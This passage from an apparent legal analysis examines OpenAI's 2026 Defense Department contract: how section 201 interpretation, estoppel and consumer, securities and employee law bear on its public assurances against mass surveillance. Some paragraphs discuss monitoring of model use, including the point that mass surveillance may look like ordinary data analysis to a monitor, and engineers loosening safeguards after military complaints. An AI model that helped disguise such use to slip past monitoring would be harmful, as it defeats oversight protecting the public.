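OpenAI might also be able to rely on what happened after signing. Its spokesperson said in September that its tools refuse uses that cross its public red lines, according to The Intercept. If the Department repeatedly asked for bulk analysis of Americans' data, was refused, and accepted that the contract required the refusals, this would be strong evidence for OpenAI's reading. Nobody has published any such exchange. Merely tolerating refusals would be ambiguous evidence, because OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety stack, and the Department could put up with a blocked request without agreeing that the contract prohibited it.

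The parties' conduct under the contract could equally hurt OpenAI. The February amendment lets the company's engineers work with the military at sites including combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. If those engineers watched staff use the system for bulk analysis for months and OpenAI raised no objection, the Department could argue that the company had accepted the Department's reading of the contract. A company that wants to preserve its public interpretation has to object when its customer acts against that interpretation. This is difficult if the engineers who see the use are unsure what the contract prohibits or cannot discuss classified work with the company's lawyers.

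The amendment's redacted "System Oversight" section might describe how the two sides raise such problems. The documents released on Google and xAI have no equivalent section.

### Whether the Department stayed silent

Michael, an under secretary who dealt with OpenAI on these terms, made the official statement most helpful to the company. On the Friday of the deal, according to QOSHE, he wrote that the Department did not spy on Americans' domestic communications, "including via commercial collection", and that doing so would be unlawful. He was therefore treating at least some use of commercial data as off limits.

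His post covers less than Waters's statement, however. It is about spying on communications, and location records or purchase histories are not obviously communications. His complaint two days later about Anthropic and public databases suggests that he may not regard analyzing purchased records as spying. He also described the Department's conduct and the law, and did not mention any clause in OpenAI's agreement.

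Statements by Jeremy Lewin of the State Department supported the opposite reading. He wrote that OpenAI's contract "flows from the touchstone of 'all lawful use'". In an earlier post, which the Hacker News user quantumwannabe copied, he described guardrails that depended on legal limits, giving the example of "mass surveillance in contravention of specific authorities". He contrasted these with what he called the subjective conditions in Anthropic's terms of service.

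Calling the deal "all lawful use" does not by itself contradict OpenAI, because the published contract contains an "all lawful purposes" clause and a contract can give a broad permission and then list exceptions. Lewin's example is a bigger problem. If the contract bars only illegal surveillance, the Department may analyse purchased data in bulk, because agencies may lawfully buy it and no law restricts that analysis, as Samir Jain told Nolan. Waters's statement would then be wrong about the data that worried critics most.

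Lewin's posts are weak as a formal objection, though. He wrote them before Waters's statement, so he was not answering her. He had no evident authority over the agreement, and he added "this is DoW's decision, not mine". A court would be unlikely to treat his posts as the Department's refusal to accept OpenAI's reading.

They could still damage OpenAI's case, because what OpenAI had reason to know also matters under section 201. A company can rely on the other side's silence only if it had no warning of a different reading. Lewin's posts and Michael's complaint about public databases were both public before the 2 March wording, and OpenAI knew that the talks with Anthropic had collapsed over this kind of data. The Department could argue that OpenAI signed knowing the Department might read the wording differently.

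If each side had reason to know that the other read the clause differently, this rule favors neither reading. The usual example is an English case from 1864, *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*. A buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*, but two ships of that name sailed from Bombay months apart. Each side said it had a different ship in mind, and the court would not make the buyer take the cotton. A court would be reluctant to leave a working military agreement unenforced. It would more likely use the other rules of interpretation to choose the most reasonable meaning of the clause, and OpenAI would lose the benefit of the Department's silence.

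In March, Alan Rozenshtein told The Intercept that OpenAI might understand its contract differently from the Department, which would be a bad position to be in and a sign of unskilled negotiation. Alternatively, he said, the company knew the red lines were empty and wanted them for public relations. He also thought Lewin's description hurt OpenAI's credibility. According to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon's Deal With OpenAI*, he said the conflicting messages at best made the company look as if it was not fully in control of the matter.

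### "The Department understands this limitation to prohibit"

If the parties signed the 2 March wording, OpenAI would not need to prove who had read which post. The first added sentence bars intentional domestic surveillance, and the second records what the Department "understands" that limit to cover.

*A Tale of Three Contracts* (Zvi, 2026) reproduces a post in which Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, played an "evil" Department lawyer looking for ways around this text. Carson thought the language was an improvement if the Department acted in good faith, because it would restrict the analysis of commercial data beyond what the law requires. But his imaginary lawyer would argue that the parties deliberately chose "understands", which is weaker than saying that the limitation "prohibits" these things. Other critics asked what would happen if the Department's understanding changed.

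Section 201 gives OpenAI a good answer to both objections. A court looks to what the parties understood the words to mean when they made the agreement, and here the Department would have put its understanding in writing, so it could not rely on a new one adopted later. Jeremy Howard passed on a similar but more guarded opinion from the head of his law firm, who thought the phrase might help a court because a contract needs a "meeting of the minds". The same lawyer warned that "applicable laws" could still change. That warning matters more than the verb, because a sentence that explains a limit normally cannot restrict more than the limit itself does.

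Carson's second argument is about the word "surveillance". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the first sentence cites, uses the word for acquiring communications with a device, so his imaginary lawyer would say that searching purchased location data is only data analysis. This argument is clever but probably wrong. FISA defines "electronic surveillance", and the contract leaves out "electronic". The second sentence also refers to surveillance through the purchase or use of commercial data, which would make no sense if buying and analysing data could never be surveillance.

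His points about "tracking" and "monitoring" are stronger. Both words suggest watching someone over time, so a single question, such as who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near 41st Street on 2 March, might not count as either. OpenAI could reply that such a search is still surveillance in the ordinary sense. The contract excerpt defines none of these words, so a court could well find the sentence ambiguous.

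The bulk-data statement could help OpenAI most here. Waters said that the system could not "collect or analyze" Americans' data in bulk, which would cover a single search of a large dataset. She said it on the day OpenAI published the new wording, which was still unsigned, so the Department could have learned of her reading before it signed. The Department would answer that she was explaining the older clause on "unconstrained monitoring". Both clauses deal with the same activity, so that answer would weaken OpenAI's argument but not defeat it.

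"Intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a wider gap. The law that lets the NSA target foreigners abroad for surveillance bars it from "intentionally" targeting Americans. The agency still collects many Americans' messages incidentally, and in 2011 it won court approval to search that material for particular Americans. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* raises the question of how the new wording would apply to this kind of collection. EFF, a digital rights group, calls such qualifiers "weasel words" whose ambiguity shields one side from accountability for breaking a contract.

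OpenAI has an answer for some of these cases, because the contract limits what the Department uses the system for, whereas the surveillance statute governs whom an agency targets when it collects data. An analyst who asks the model to find a named American in a foreign intelligence database has made a deliberate choice, however the message got there. But an analyst who runs a broad search for foreign contacts and receives thousands of Americans' records could say the result was unintended. Howard's lawyer was surprised that the wording did not at least cover recklessness, where a user knows of the risk and goes ahead. Tillipman also thought the wording was better but that "intentionally" left the government a great deal of room.

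### Barak and Smith on what a contract is for

Barak defended the deal in a personal blog post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), which he said did not represent OpenAI's views. He thought people were focusing too much on the "legalese". In his view, a contract matters as "a shared understanding between OpenAI and the DoW" of what the models will and will not do. He was glad the two sides had been explicit about mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercial data.

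He did not consider the contract sufficient, and wrote that the real test would be OpenAI's safeguards and its ability to monitor how people used the model. He argued that the safeguards did not have to be perfect, because mass surveillance needs a very large number of requests, and a system that misses some can still stop the programme.

Zvi also thought the deal rested mainly on trust, with the Department trusting OpenAI to deliver and OpenAI trusting the Department to use the system honourably. He considered that a legitimate choice, but said OpenAI should admit it and stop claiming protections the contract did not provide.

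Tom Smith, who says he has no affiliation with the Department or any major AI company, replied to Barak that the main purpose of a contract is to provide a remedy when a shared understanding fails. He gave the example of his lease. He and his landlord both understood that the landlord would repair the dishwasher, but when it broke and the landlord did nothing, Smith was glad to have legal rights. He thought OpenAI's contract had to hold even if the Department argued as hard as it could and tried every loophole. He also doubted the Department's good faith after its treatment of Anthropic, and asked whether Barak had read the whole contract.

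Smith thought that vague wording would hurt OpenAI more than the Department. The Department can act on its own reading immediately, whereas OpenAI has to decide whether to enforce its reading without knowing who would win in court. He suggested replacing the Department's "understanding" with a plain prohibition and defining "surveillance", "tracking" and "monitoring". The Department might refuse, since it has insisted that companies should not restrict it beyond the law. Smith thought that was a reason to ask, because a refusal would show OpenAI that the two sides did not share an understanding.

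Barak agreed that the wording would matter in court but thought a lawsuit very unlikely. He said that if the government attempted mass surveillance, a court case would be a good way to expose it. His argument depends on OpenAI finding out about the surveillance, but much of the use would be classified, and another reader told him that mass surveillance might look like ordinary data analysis to anyone monitoring the requests. Barak accepted that the intelligence agencies' work would be especially hard to distinguish from misuse, and said this was one reason he was happy OpenAI was not serving them for now.

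Contract law partly supports both men. Section 201 makes a shared understanding binding, as Barak would want, but a party must be able to prove that understanding if the other side later denies it. The officials who reached it may have left by then, and their successors will have the signed text and whatever the negotiators wrote down. OpenAI's public statements would show them what the company believed, but only the Department's words or conduct could show that it agreed.

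## Estoppel: holding a party to an assurance it gave

If OpenAI cannot prove that the Department read the contract the same way, it could still argue that an official gave it an assurance, that it acted on the assurance, and that the Department should be held to it. Lawyers call this argument estoppel. It does not depend on the wording of the contract, so it seems well suited to assurances left out of the text, but it almost never succeeds against the federal government.

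### Estoppel, waiver and interpretation

Equitable estoppel stops a party from denying a fact that it led another party to rely on. Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a contract. A party waives an existing right by deliberately giving it up. Unlike estoppel, contract interpretation does not require reliance.

Suppose a contract requires a supplier to deliver a machine by 1 June. If the customer says it won't insist on the date, it has waived its right to delivery by then. If the customer wrongly says that its warehouse is closed until July, and the supplier therefore delivers late, equitable estoppel stops the customer from complaining about the delay. If the customer promises to buy a second machine next year, and the supplier expands its factory to build it, promissory estoppel may give the supplier a claim even though they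 never signed a second contract. By contrast, a dispute over whether "delivery" includes installation is a matter of interpretation.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984) sets out the usual elements of equitable estoppel. One party must make a definite misrepresentation of fact, with reason to believe that the other will rely on it. The other must reasonably rely on it and end up worse off as a result. Reliance is not reasonable if that party knew or should have known the truth. For promissory estoppel, the *Restatement* of contract law replaces the misrepresentation with a promise that the speaker should expect the other side to act on. A court enforces the promise only if it cannot otherwise avoid an injustice.

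In a lawsuit, promissory estoppel can be the basis of a claim, whereas equitable estoppel normally only blocks an argument the other side wants to make.

### Why estoppel rarely works against the United States

In *Heckler*, a nonprofit home health care provider asked whether Medicare would reimburse salaries already covered by a federal jobs grant. The insurance company that handled its Medicare claims said yes orally and repeated the advice over several years. The provider's annual budget grew from about $200,000 to about $900,000. Then the government decided the advice was wrong and demanded $71,480 back.

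The Supreme Court ruled for the government. It found that the provider had lost only money it should never have received, and had unreasonably relied on spoken advice from an intermediary with no power to decide policy. The Court reasoned that putting advice in writing makes its author think and lets others check the result. The government asked for a flat rule against estoppel, but the Court refused to rule out a case in which citizens' interest in "some minimum standard of decency, honor, and reliability" might prevail. Justice Rehnquist, who agreed with the result, thought that even this gave too much encouragement to future claimants.

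Six years later, in *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court barred most estoppel claims for money against the government. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn driving a school bus. The staff gave him an out-of-date rule, in person and on an official form. He earned too much and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993. The Court held that the Constitution lets the Treasury pay out only what Congress has authorized, so an official's mistake could not entitle him to the money. It also noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

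*Richmond* would not directly defeat OpenAI if the company wanted to limit what the Department does and was not seeking a payment that a statute forbids. The Federal Circuit has a separate requirement that would be harder to meet. Its decision in *Zacharin v. United States* (2000) involved an Army engineer who had invented a fabric device to slow small bombs as they fell. Army lawyers applied for a patent on his behalf more than a year after the Army had ordered 6,000 of the devices, which made the patent invalid. He argued that the government could not rely on that delay because its own lawyers had known of the order and never warned him.

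The court held that anyone estopping the government must prove "affirmative misconduct" as well as the ordinary elements, and noted that every other federal appeals court agreed. The lawyers' silence was not affirmative misconduct. Zacharin also knew about the order because he had personally inspected the devices for the Army.

Some older case law supports giving the government less protection from estoppel when it acts like a business. In *Portmann v. United States* (1982), the Seventh Circuit allowed a customer to argue estoppel against the Postal Service over insurance for express mail. But *Portmann* predates *Heckler* and does not bind the Federal Circuit, and a classified military service is not much like express mail.

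Promissory estoppel faces an earlier obstacle, because the United States can be sued only where it has agreed to be. The Tucker Act covers contracts that the parties made in words or by their conduct, but not obligations that a court imposes out of fairness when the parties never agreed. Courts treat promissory estoppel as one of these imposed obligations. The Federal Circuit (2026) repeated the limit in April, in a suit over enlistment in the Marine Corps.

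The closest recent ruling on officials' public statements is *PTA-FLA, Inc. v. United States*, which the Court of Federal Claims decided in July 2026. Congress had created a program to reimburse telecommunications companies for replacing Chinese-made equipment. PTA-FLA said it dismantled its network early because Federal Communications Commission officials urged companies in a webinar to act without delay and told them that those who moved early could still qualify. It asked for almost $274 million. During argument, the government's lawyer challenged the idea that a webinar could create a contract.

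The court dismissed the case because Congress had assigned such disputes to another forum, so the rest of the opinion gives alternative reasons. The court said that officials had not offered companies a contract by encouraging them to apply, and that it could not hear a claim based only on the company's reliance.

Contractors have recently succeeded on similar facts, but on theories other than estoppel. Arnold & Porter's *The Wheels of CDA Case Law Go Round and Round* (2023) describes a Navy contractor called Consorzio, which kept working after a deadline because the Navy's conduct suggested that it would not enforce the date. Applying a form of waiver, a board of contract appeals held that the contractor could not be late when no date was in force, and converted a termination for default into one for the government's convenience. Crowell & Moring's *Funny Money* describes a business that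 returned damaged coins to the US Mint, which accepted them and then refused to pay. The business got its case reinstated by showing a contract implied by conduct. Bloomberg Law's *California Covid-19 Tester Can Advance Breach Suit Against US* (2026) reports that a Covid-19 testing laboratory defeated part of a motion to dismiss in April 2026 by pleading an actual offer and acceptance.

Estoppel has occasionally worked for people who were not contractors. In the Third Circuit's *Fredericks v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1997), a taxpayer showed that the IRS had misled him for years about a form that extended its time to assess his tax. OpenAI would need to show something comparable, and the evidence for the no-plans assurance is much weaker.

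### Who gave the no-plans assurance

OpenAI is the only known source for the assurance that the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning it. In its original blog post, OpenAI wrote that this was "clear in our interaction", which could mean that the Department gave a direct answer to a direct question, or that OpenAI's negotiators formed an impression over several days. In its update of 2 March, OpenAI used warmer language, writing that the Department "made clear it shares our commitment" to keeping the company's tools out of domestic surveillance.

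A court would need to know exactly what was said, because estoppel requires a definite statement. It would also need to know who said it, because estoppel does not excuse a lack of actual authority. If the assurance was spoken, *Heckler* also weighs against estoppel.

Emil Michael denied, in a written post under his own name, that the Department spied on Americans' domestic communications. But he addressed the post to the public, and his authority over the agreement is unproven.

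### Whether it was a promise

In the Federal Circuit's *Chattler v. United States* (2011), a traveler paid $60 extra for a passport that the application form said the State Department would process in three workdays. It took far longer, and she sued for breach of contract. The court held that the government takes on an obligation only by stating an undertaking, and that a "mere prediction or statement of opinion or intention" is not one. The ruling was about contract offers, but promissory estoppel also requires a promise, so a court would probably apply the same distinction.

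The Department's assurance expresses an opinion and an intention rather than a promise. That the Department "considers" mass domestic surveillance illegal is an opinion about the law. That it "was not planning" such surveillance describes its intentions in February 2026, which could later change without making the statement false. To make a promise, an official could have said that the Department would not use the system for mass domestic surveillance while the agreement lasted. Sharing a "commitment" sounds closer to a promise, but the phrase is OpenAI's, and it still leaves open what the Department undertook to do.

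Equitable estoppel can rest on a false statement of fact without any promise, and a statement about present plans can qualify. OpenAI would have to show that the Department already intended to carry out mass domestic surveillance when the official denied it. It might start with Michael's wish to use Anthropic's models on commercial data. But if the Department does not regard that use as mass surveillance, the official may have made a misleading statement while believing it, and OpenAI would have trouble proving it was false.

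### Whether signing was reliance

OpenAI signed after receiving the assurance, as reliance requires, but it would also have to show that the assurance affected its decision. Its own blog post makes this difficult. Asked whether the deal would enable mass surveillance, the company said it was confident this could not happen because of its safety stack, the contract language, existing laws and the presence of its own staff. It did not mention the Department's intentions there. It gave other reasons for signing, including that the military needed strong AI models and that it hoped to calm relations between the Department and the AI companies.

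The reliance must also be reasonable. OpenAI wrote that it had "ensured" that the contract made explicit that mass domestic surveillance falls outside lawful use. If the contract does make this explicit, OpenAI has a contract claim and does not need estoppel. If it does not, OpenAI had the contract and could see the omission. *Heckler* quotes a treatise under which a party cannot claim to have been misled if it could have learned the truth with ordinary care. As with the NSA statement, a court would ask why OpenAI had not requested a sentence recording the assurance.

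### What the harm would be

The Supreme Court asked in *Heckler* whether the health provider would be significantly worse off than if it had never received the money. For OpenAI, the question would be whether it is significantly worse off than if it had never signed. The company has gained a customer, and by its own account it can terminate the contract if the Department violates the terms, so it looks able to recover much of the position it had before signing.

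OpenAI did suffer after the announcement. Tillipman mentions a user boycott that helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store, and an open letter supporting Anthropic that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed. But the public was reacting to the deal, and the Department had not broken any assurance at that point. If mass surveillance came to light later, OpenAI might lose more customers and staff, and it could try to prove how much of that loss the broken assurance caused. The people whose records the Department searched would have the more serious injury, but they are not parties to the agreement and received no assurance.

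OpenAI could argue more convincingly that it lost the chance to bargain. If the official had said that the Department might analyze Americans' records in bulk, OpenAI could have demanded a ban before giving it access to the models. A court could accept the loss of that chance as a change of position. The Department would point out that OpenAI reopened the surveillance terms three days after signing, which suggests that it had lost little bargaining power by then.

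### Misconduct, and a narrower use of the assurance

Even if OpenAI proved all of this, it would still have to prove affirmative misconduct. A change of plan would not be enough, and under *Zacharin*, neither would the Department's failure to correct the blog post. OpenAI would probably need internal documents showing that an official knew of a surveillance program and lied about it to get the contract signed. Those documents would almost certainly be classified.

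Waiver would not solve this problem. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", and a party does not give up a right by saying it has no plans to use it.

The assurance might be more useful to OpenAI as a defense. Suppose its safety stack blocked a bulk search of Americans' records and the Department complained that OpenAI had interfered with a lawful use. OpenAI could answer that the Department had itself described mass domestic surveillance as illegal. The bar on promissory estoppel claims would not matter, because OpenAI would not be making a claim. If a court found "lawful purposes" ambiguous, OpenAI could also avoid estoppel and offer the assurance as evidence that neither side understood the phrase to include mass surveillance. It would then not have to show misconduct, reliance or harm, but it would have to prove that the conversation took place and that "mass surveillance" covered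 the use in question.

### When the Department relies on what a company did

The government can argue estoppel against a contractor much more easily than a contractor can against the government, because the special protections against estoppel cover only the government. In the Federal Circuit's *Mabus v. General Dynamics C4 Systems, Inc.* (2011), the Navy's contract to buy radios allowed it to place orders by mail but not by email. The Navy emailed its orders anyway, and General Dynamics filled thirteen of them without objecting. The last orders came at prices so low that the company stood to lose money. It waited until the ordering period had expired, then rejected those orders because they had arrived by email.

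The court held, over one dissent, that General Dynamics could not rely on the clause it had ignored for years. It asked only whether the company's conduct was misleading, whether the Navy relied on it, and whether the Navy suffered material harm. The conduct could include silence, and the Navy did not have to prove the kind of misconduct that Zacharin had failed to show. The Navy should have known its own contract, but that did not matter because it could not have known that General Dynamics intended to start enforcing the clause.

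The Department does not always win these arguments. PubK describes a case in which the Navy installed extra copies of a program made by the engineering company ABB on its aircraft carriers. A board rejected the Navy's estoppel defense because there was no evidence that ABB had known about the copies and kept quiet.

### Altman's remarks to staff

The best-known company statement the Department might use is Sam Altman's remark at a staff meeting on 3 March, "You do not get to make operational decisions". According to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, citing a person familiar with the meeting, Altman said the Department would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas. He also suggested that Anthropic's wish for a say in such matters may have contributed to its quarrel with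 the Department.

Altman's remark is a weak basis for estoppel. He was speaking to employees, and the Department learned of the remark through the press if it did not already know his views. It had signed the February amendment four days earlier, so it could not have relied on the remark when it signed. It might say that commanders later planned operations on the understanding that OpenAI would not interfere, and a refusal mid-operation could do real harm. But OpenAI had publicly announced that it kept full discretion over its safety stack, so the Department had clear warning that the model might refuse some requests. Deciding whether to carry out a strike is also different from deciding what a model will help with.

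The remark would be more useful to the Department as evidence of what the contract means. Under the federal rules of evidence, a party may use its opponent's statements against it, but normally faces a hearsay objection if it offers its own past statements to prove that they are true. OpenAI would therefore have more trouble using Altman's 27 February remark to staff that the government would accept a refusal, except to show what the company believed at the time. The Department would still need a recording or a witness, since an anonymous account in a news story proves little in court.

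Either side could use another remark that Tillipman quotes from the 3 March meeting. Altman hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Tillipman takes this to mean that the government tolerates the safeguards without being bound to accept them. The Department could argue the same, but OpenAI could reply that nobody who heard the remark would expect the company to switch the safeguards off.

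The Department would have less need to rely on an executive's statements against Google, because Google's agreement reportedly denies the company any right to veto lawful operational decisions.

### Whether an executive's post can bind the company

A chief executive's public promise can bind a company if it meets the ordinary tests, which require an undertaking made to the party that wants to enforce it or meant for that party to act on. Most executive posts about these agreements fail those tests. When Altman announced on X that the parties had put OpenAI's principles into the agreement, he was describing a document the Department had already signed, so the Department could not say he had misled it about the contents.

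Some statements in OpenAI's blog post look more like promises. For instance, it says the company "will have" cleared engineers helping the government. If OpenAI withdrew those engineers, the Department might argue that it had planned on having them. But the post lists the engineers as part of the agreement, so a court would look to the agreement for the duty and would be unlikely to find a separate promise in the post. Courts generally do not use promissory estoppel to add duties on a subject that a written contract already covers.

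Other employees' writing matters less as promises than as evidence. The rule on an opponent's statements also covers what employees say about matters within their job, so the Department could quote Katrina Mulligan's concession about commercial datasets, at least in a dispute about the February text. Boaz Barak's personal blog would be harder to use this way, because the contract may have been outside his job.

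OpenAI's conduct could bind it more firmly than any of these statements. If its engineers loosened the safeguards each time a military user complained, and the company then refused a similar request at a critical moment, the Department could compare the refusal to General Dynamics's sudden objection to email. OpenAI could reduce that risk by telling the agreements officer in writing that each exception applies only once. Many contracts also include a clause that preserves a party's rights when it fails to enforce them, though courts sometimes find that a long enough pattern of conduct waives that clause too.

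## Legal duties to customers, investors and employees

OpenAI addressed most of its explanations to the public, which includes its subscribers, investors and staff. Even if a statement does not affect OpenAI's contract with the Department, the company can be liable to people who relied on it. Courts in deception cases ask whether a statement was true and whom it misled, and it need not be part of a contract. If a judge ruled against OpenAI and held that the Department could open the system to the NSA without a new agreement, the ruling would give a customer who had trusted the NSA statement good evidence that part of it was wrong.

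### Why outsiders usually cannot enforce the agreement

A third-party beneficiary is someone who did not sign a contract but can enforce it because the signers intended them to have that right. For example, a widow can collect on her husband's life insurance, although only he and the insurer signed the policy. If the Department searched an American's location records, that person might likewise try to enforce the contract's limits on surveillance.

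It is difficult for outsiders to sue to enforce government contracts, because almost all of these contracts are meant to benefit the public and courts will not let every member of the public sue. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a California county that ran health facilities for the poor sued nine drug manufacturers for overcharging. The manufacturers had signed agreements with the federal government that capped their prices and named such facilities as the recipients of the discount. The Court ruled against the county without dissent. The agreements only repeated price limits from a statute, and because Congress had not let the facilities sue under that statute, they could not sue under the agreements either. The Court also noted that Congress had barred the government from disclosing the prices a facility would need to prove its case.

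Much of OpenAI's published text has the same weakness, because it is a promise to comply with laws that already bind the Department. The 2 March wording is more promising if the parties signed it, because they negotiated it and it covers purchased data that agencies may otherwise lawfully use. In *Astra*, the Court noted that the county had not alleged a breach of any duty found only in the contract, and left open whether an agency can authorize outsiders to sue.

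But nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the parties meant to give the public that right. The Department made the promise about surveillance, so the claim would be against the United States, probably in the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards money. *Astra* cites a 2001 decision, *Dewakuku v. Martinez*, in which the Federal Circuit rejected an outsider's suit on a government contract.

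### Whether "cannot happen" is a fact, a forecast or an opinion

A deception claim normally requires a false or misleading statement of fact. OpenAI's February blog post mixes claims of fact with opinions, forecasts and sales talk. It makes a claim of fact when it says the contract "explicitly references" today's laws and policies, which anyone with the full contract could check. The company gave an opinion when it wrote that it thought its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's, and a forecast when it wrote that it did not expect the government to violate the terms. "Strong contractual protections" is close to sales talk, which courts call puffery and consider too vague for a reasonable person to rely on.

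OpenAI's answer about mass surveillance is harder to classify. The company wrote that it was "confident that this cannot happen", relying on its safety stack and existing law as well as the contract's text. "Cannot" sounds like a fact about how the system works, but "confident" presents it as the company's judgment. A court would probably treat the sentence as an opinion about the future that rests on factual claims about the present.

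A statement of opinion can still mislead investors. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law, and the government later sued it over kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that an opinion can create liability if the speaker does not hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. The Court also held that an opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The decision concerned share offerings, but its reasoning is a useful guide to other claims.

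Nothing public shows that OpenAI's leaders doubted their answer. A plaintiff could more easily attack the grounds they gave for it, because neither the February text nor existing law clearly stopped the Department from analyzing purchased data, the use that critics feared most. Transformer concluded at the time that the surveillance claim "appears to be misleading at best". After the 2 March change, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, according to TechRadar. His remark would help a plaintiff argue that the February text was weak, but it does not show what the company knew when it published the answer.

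The Court in *Omnicare* gave the example of a company that misleads by calling its conduct lawful without disclosing that it knows the federal government disagrees. OpenAI would be in a similar position if the Department's negotiators had told it that they considered bulk analysis of purchased data lawful and permitted.

The company has two good defenses. It published the clauses it relied on alongside its answer, and readers found the gaps within days. The phrase "mass surveillance" also has no settled meaning, although an ordinary customer would probably apply it to a system that profiles millions of Americans from purchased records.

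The blog post's answer on weapons is easier to challenge. Its claim that a cloud deployment cannot power fully autonomous weapons is about engineering, so experts could test it without seeing the contract. OpenAI also wrote that its architecture would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. If its staff cannot see enough of the classified use to do that, the claim is false regardless of the contract's terms.

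### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it, so a misled customer can complain to the agency but cannot sue under the statute. Under a policy adopted in 1983, the agency must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove intent to deceive. According to Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards*, the FTC judges claims about an AI system's capabilities by the same standard as claims about any other product.

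The FTC's case against Zoom, the video-call company, is a close comparison because it involved a privacy promise about what a system could not do. Zoom had told users their calls had end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even Zoom from listening. In 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom kept the keys that could unlock those meetings. Zoom settled without admitting wrongdoing and had to set up a security program and stop misrepresenting its protections. The settlement gave users no money, but Zoom later settled a separate class action over this and other complaints for $85 million.

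The FTC would have some evidence that OpenAI's military terms mattered to customers. EFF cites early reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300% after the company announced the deal. The FTC could also use its substantiation rule, which requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The agency could then ask what tests or contract terms supported OpenAI's claims on 28 February, without first proving that mass surveillance had occurred.

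Even a successful FTC case would probably end in an order to correct the misleading statements and not make new ones. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's main way of getting refunds directly from a court, and a first violation of section 5 usually brings no fine. A case is also unlikely for now, because the FTC would have to accuse a company of misdescribing a deal that the Trump administration signed and defends.

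### California's consumer laws

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its False Advertising Law prohibits untrue or misleading statements made to sell something. The usual test under both is whether the public is likely to be deceived. The main obstacle for a suit over military terms is that OpenAI was discussing a government contract, not advertising ChatGPT.

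The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Critics had accused Nike of tolerating abuse and low pay at the Asian factories that made its shoes, and the company replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued, alleging that the replies were false. Nike argued that the First Amendment fully protected them as part of a public debate. The court held, 4–3, that they were commercial speech, which the state can punish if it is false or misleading, because a business had made factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included customers in order to promote sales. The court did not decide whether the claims were true.

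OpenAI's blog post fits that description fairly well, because the company published it during a customer boycott and made factual claims about its own contract and technology. Boaz Barak's personal blog post fits less well, because he was not writing for the company. OpenAI could still raise a First Amendment defense. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review *Kasky* but dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding the First Amendment question. Nike settled for $1.5 million, which went to a labor rights group.

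Kasky could not bring his case today, because he had not bought anything because of Nike's statements. California voters changed the law in 2004 to require that a private plaintiff have lost money or property because of the deception. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court found that buyers of locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." met this test because they said they would not have bought the locks otherwise. A ChatGPT subscriber could argue that she kept paying only because of OpenAI's assurances. Free users and people who left in protest would have no such payment to cite.

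A private plaintiff who wins can get a court order stopping the practice and a refund, but not damages. One subscriber's refund would be small, so a claim would make financial sense only as a class action. The attorney general and some local prosecutors do not need to show that anyone lost money on a purchase, and can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under each law.

### Investors

The main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers private share sales as well as trades on an exchange. Both the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors who bought or sold shares can enforce it. An investor must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a material false statement, that she relied on it, and that she lost money when the truth came out. The SEC does not need to show reliance or loss. An investor who wins usually receives damages for her loss.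 Business Law Today notes that this rule and a related statute are the main source of liability for companies that exaggerate their AI.

An investor would find it hard to prove materiality from the contract's value alone, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. They would need to show that OpenAI would have lost customers, staff or other business if the truth had been public, and the boycott gives that argument some support.

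Publicly traded companies such as Google's parent, Alphabet, face a greater risk of investor suits than private companies do. Courts presume that anyone who buys on an efficient market relies on public statements that affect the price, while an investor in a private company has to prove that she personally relied on the statement. But Google has made few statements an investor could sue over. Its spokesperson's remark about a consensus on surveillance and weapons was close to opinion and no more reassuring than the leaked contract text.

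Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 sets a stricter rule for the registration statement a company files to sell shares to the public. People who bought the registered shares can recover their losses if the filing contained a material falsehood, without showing that the company knew. Directors and banks involved in the sale can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. OpenAI's unconditional July statement on autonomous weapons would normally come under Rule 10b-5. In a registration statement, the same words would expose the company to section 11 if the signed clause still depended on whether another rule requires human control. Federal law protects some forecasts that come with proper warnings, but not in a company's first public offering.

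Investors who only held their shares cannot sue under Rule 10b-5, but California allows some of them to sue for ordinary fraud. In *Small v. Fritz Companies* (2003), the California Supreme Court accepted that a person can rely on a lie by deciding not to sell. It required these investors to give specifics, such as how many shares they would have sold and when.

### Employees

OpenAI's staff received some of the most direct assurances, including Sam Altman's remarks to them on 27 February. He later posted on X a memo he had first sent to employees, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. In it, he quoted the new surveillance wording and said the company would add it to the agreement.

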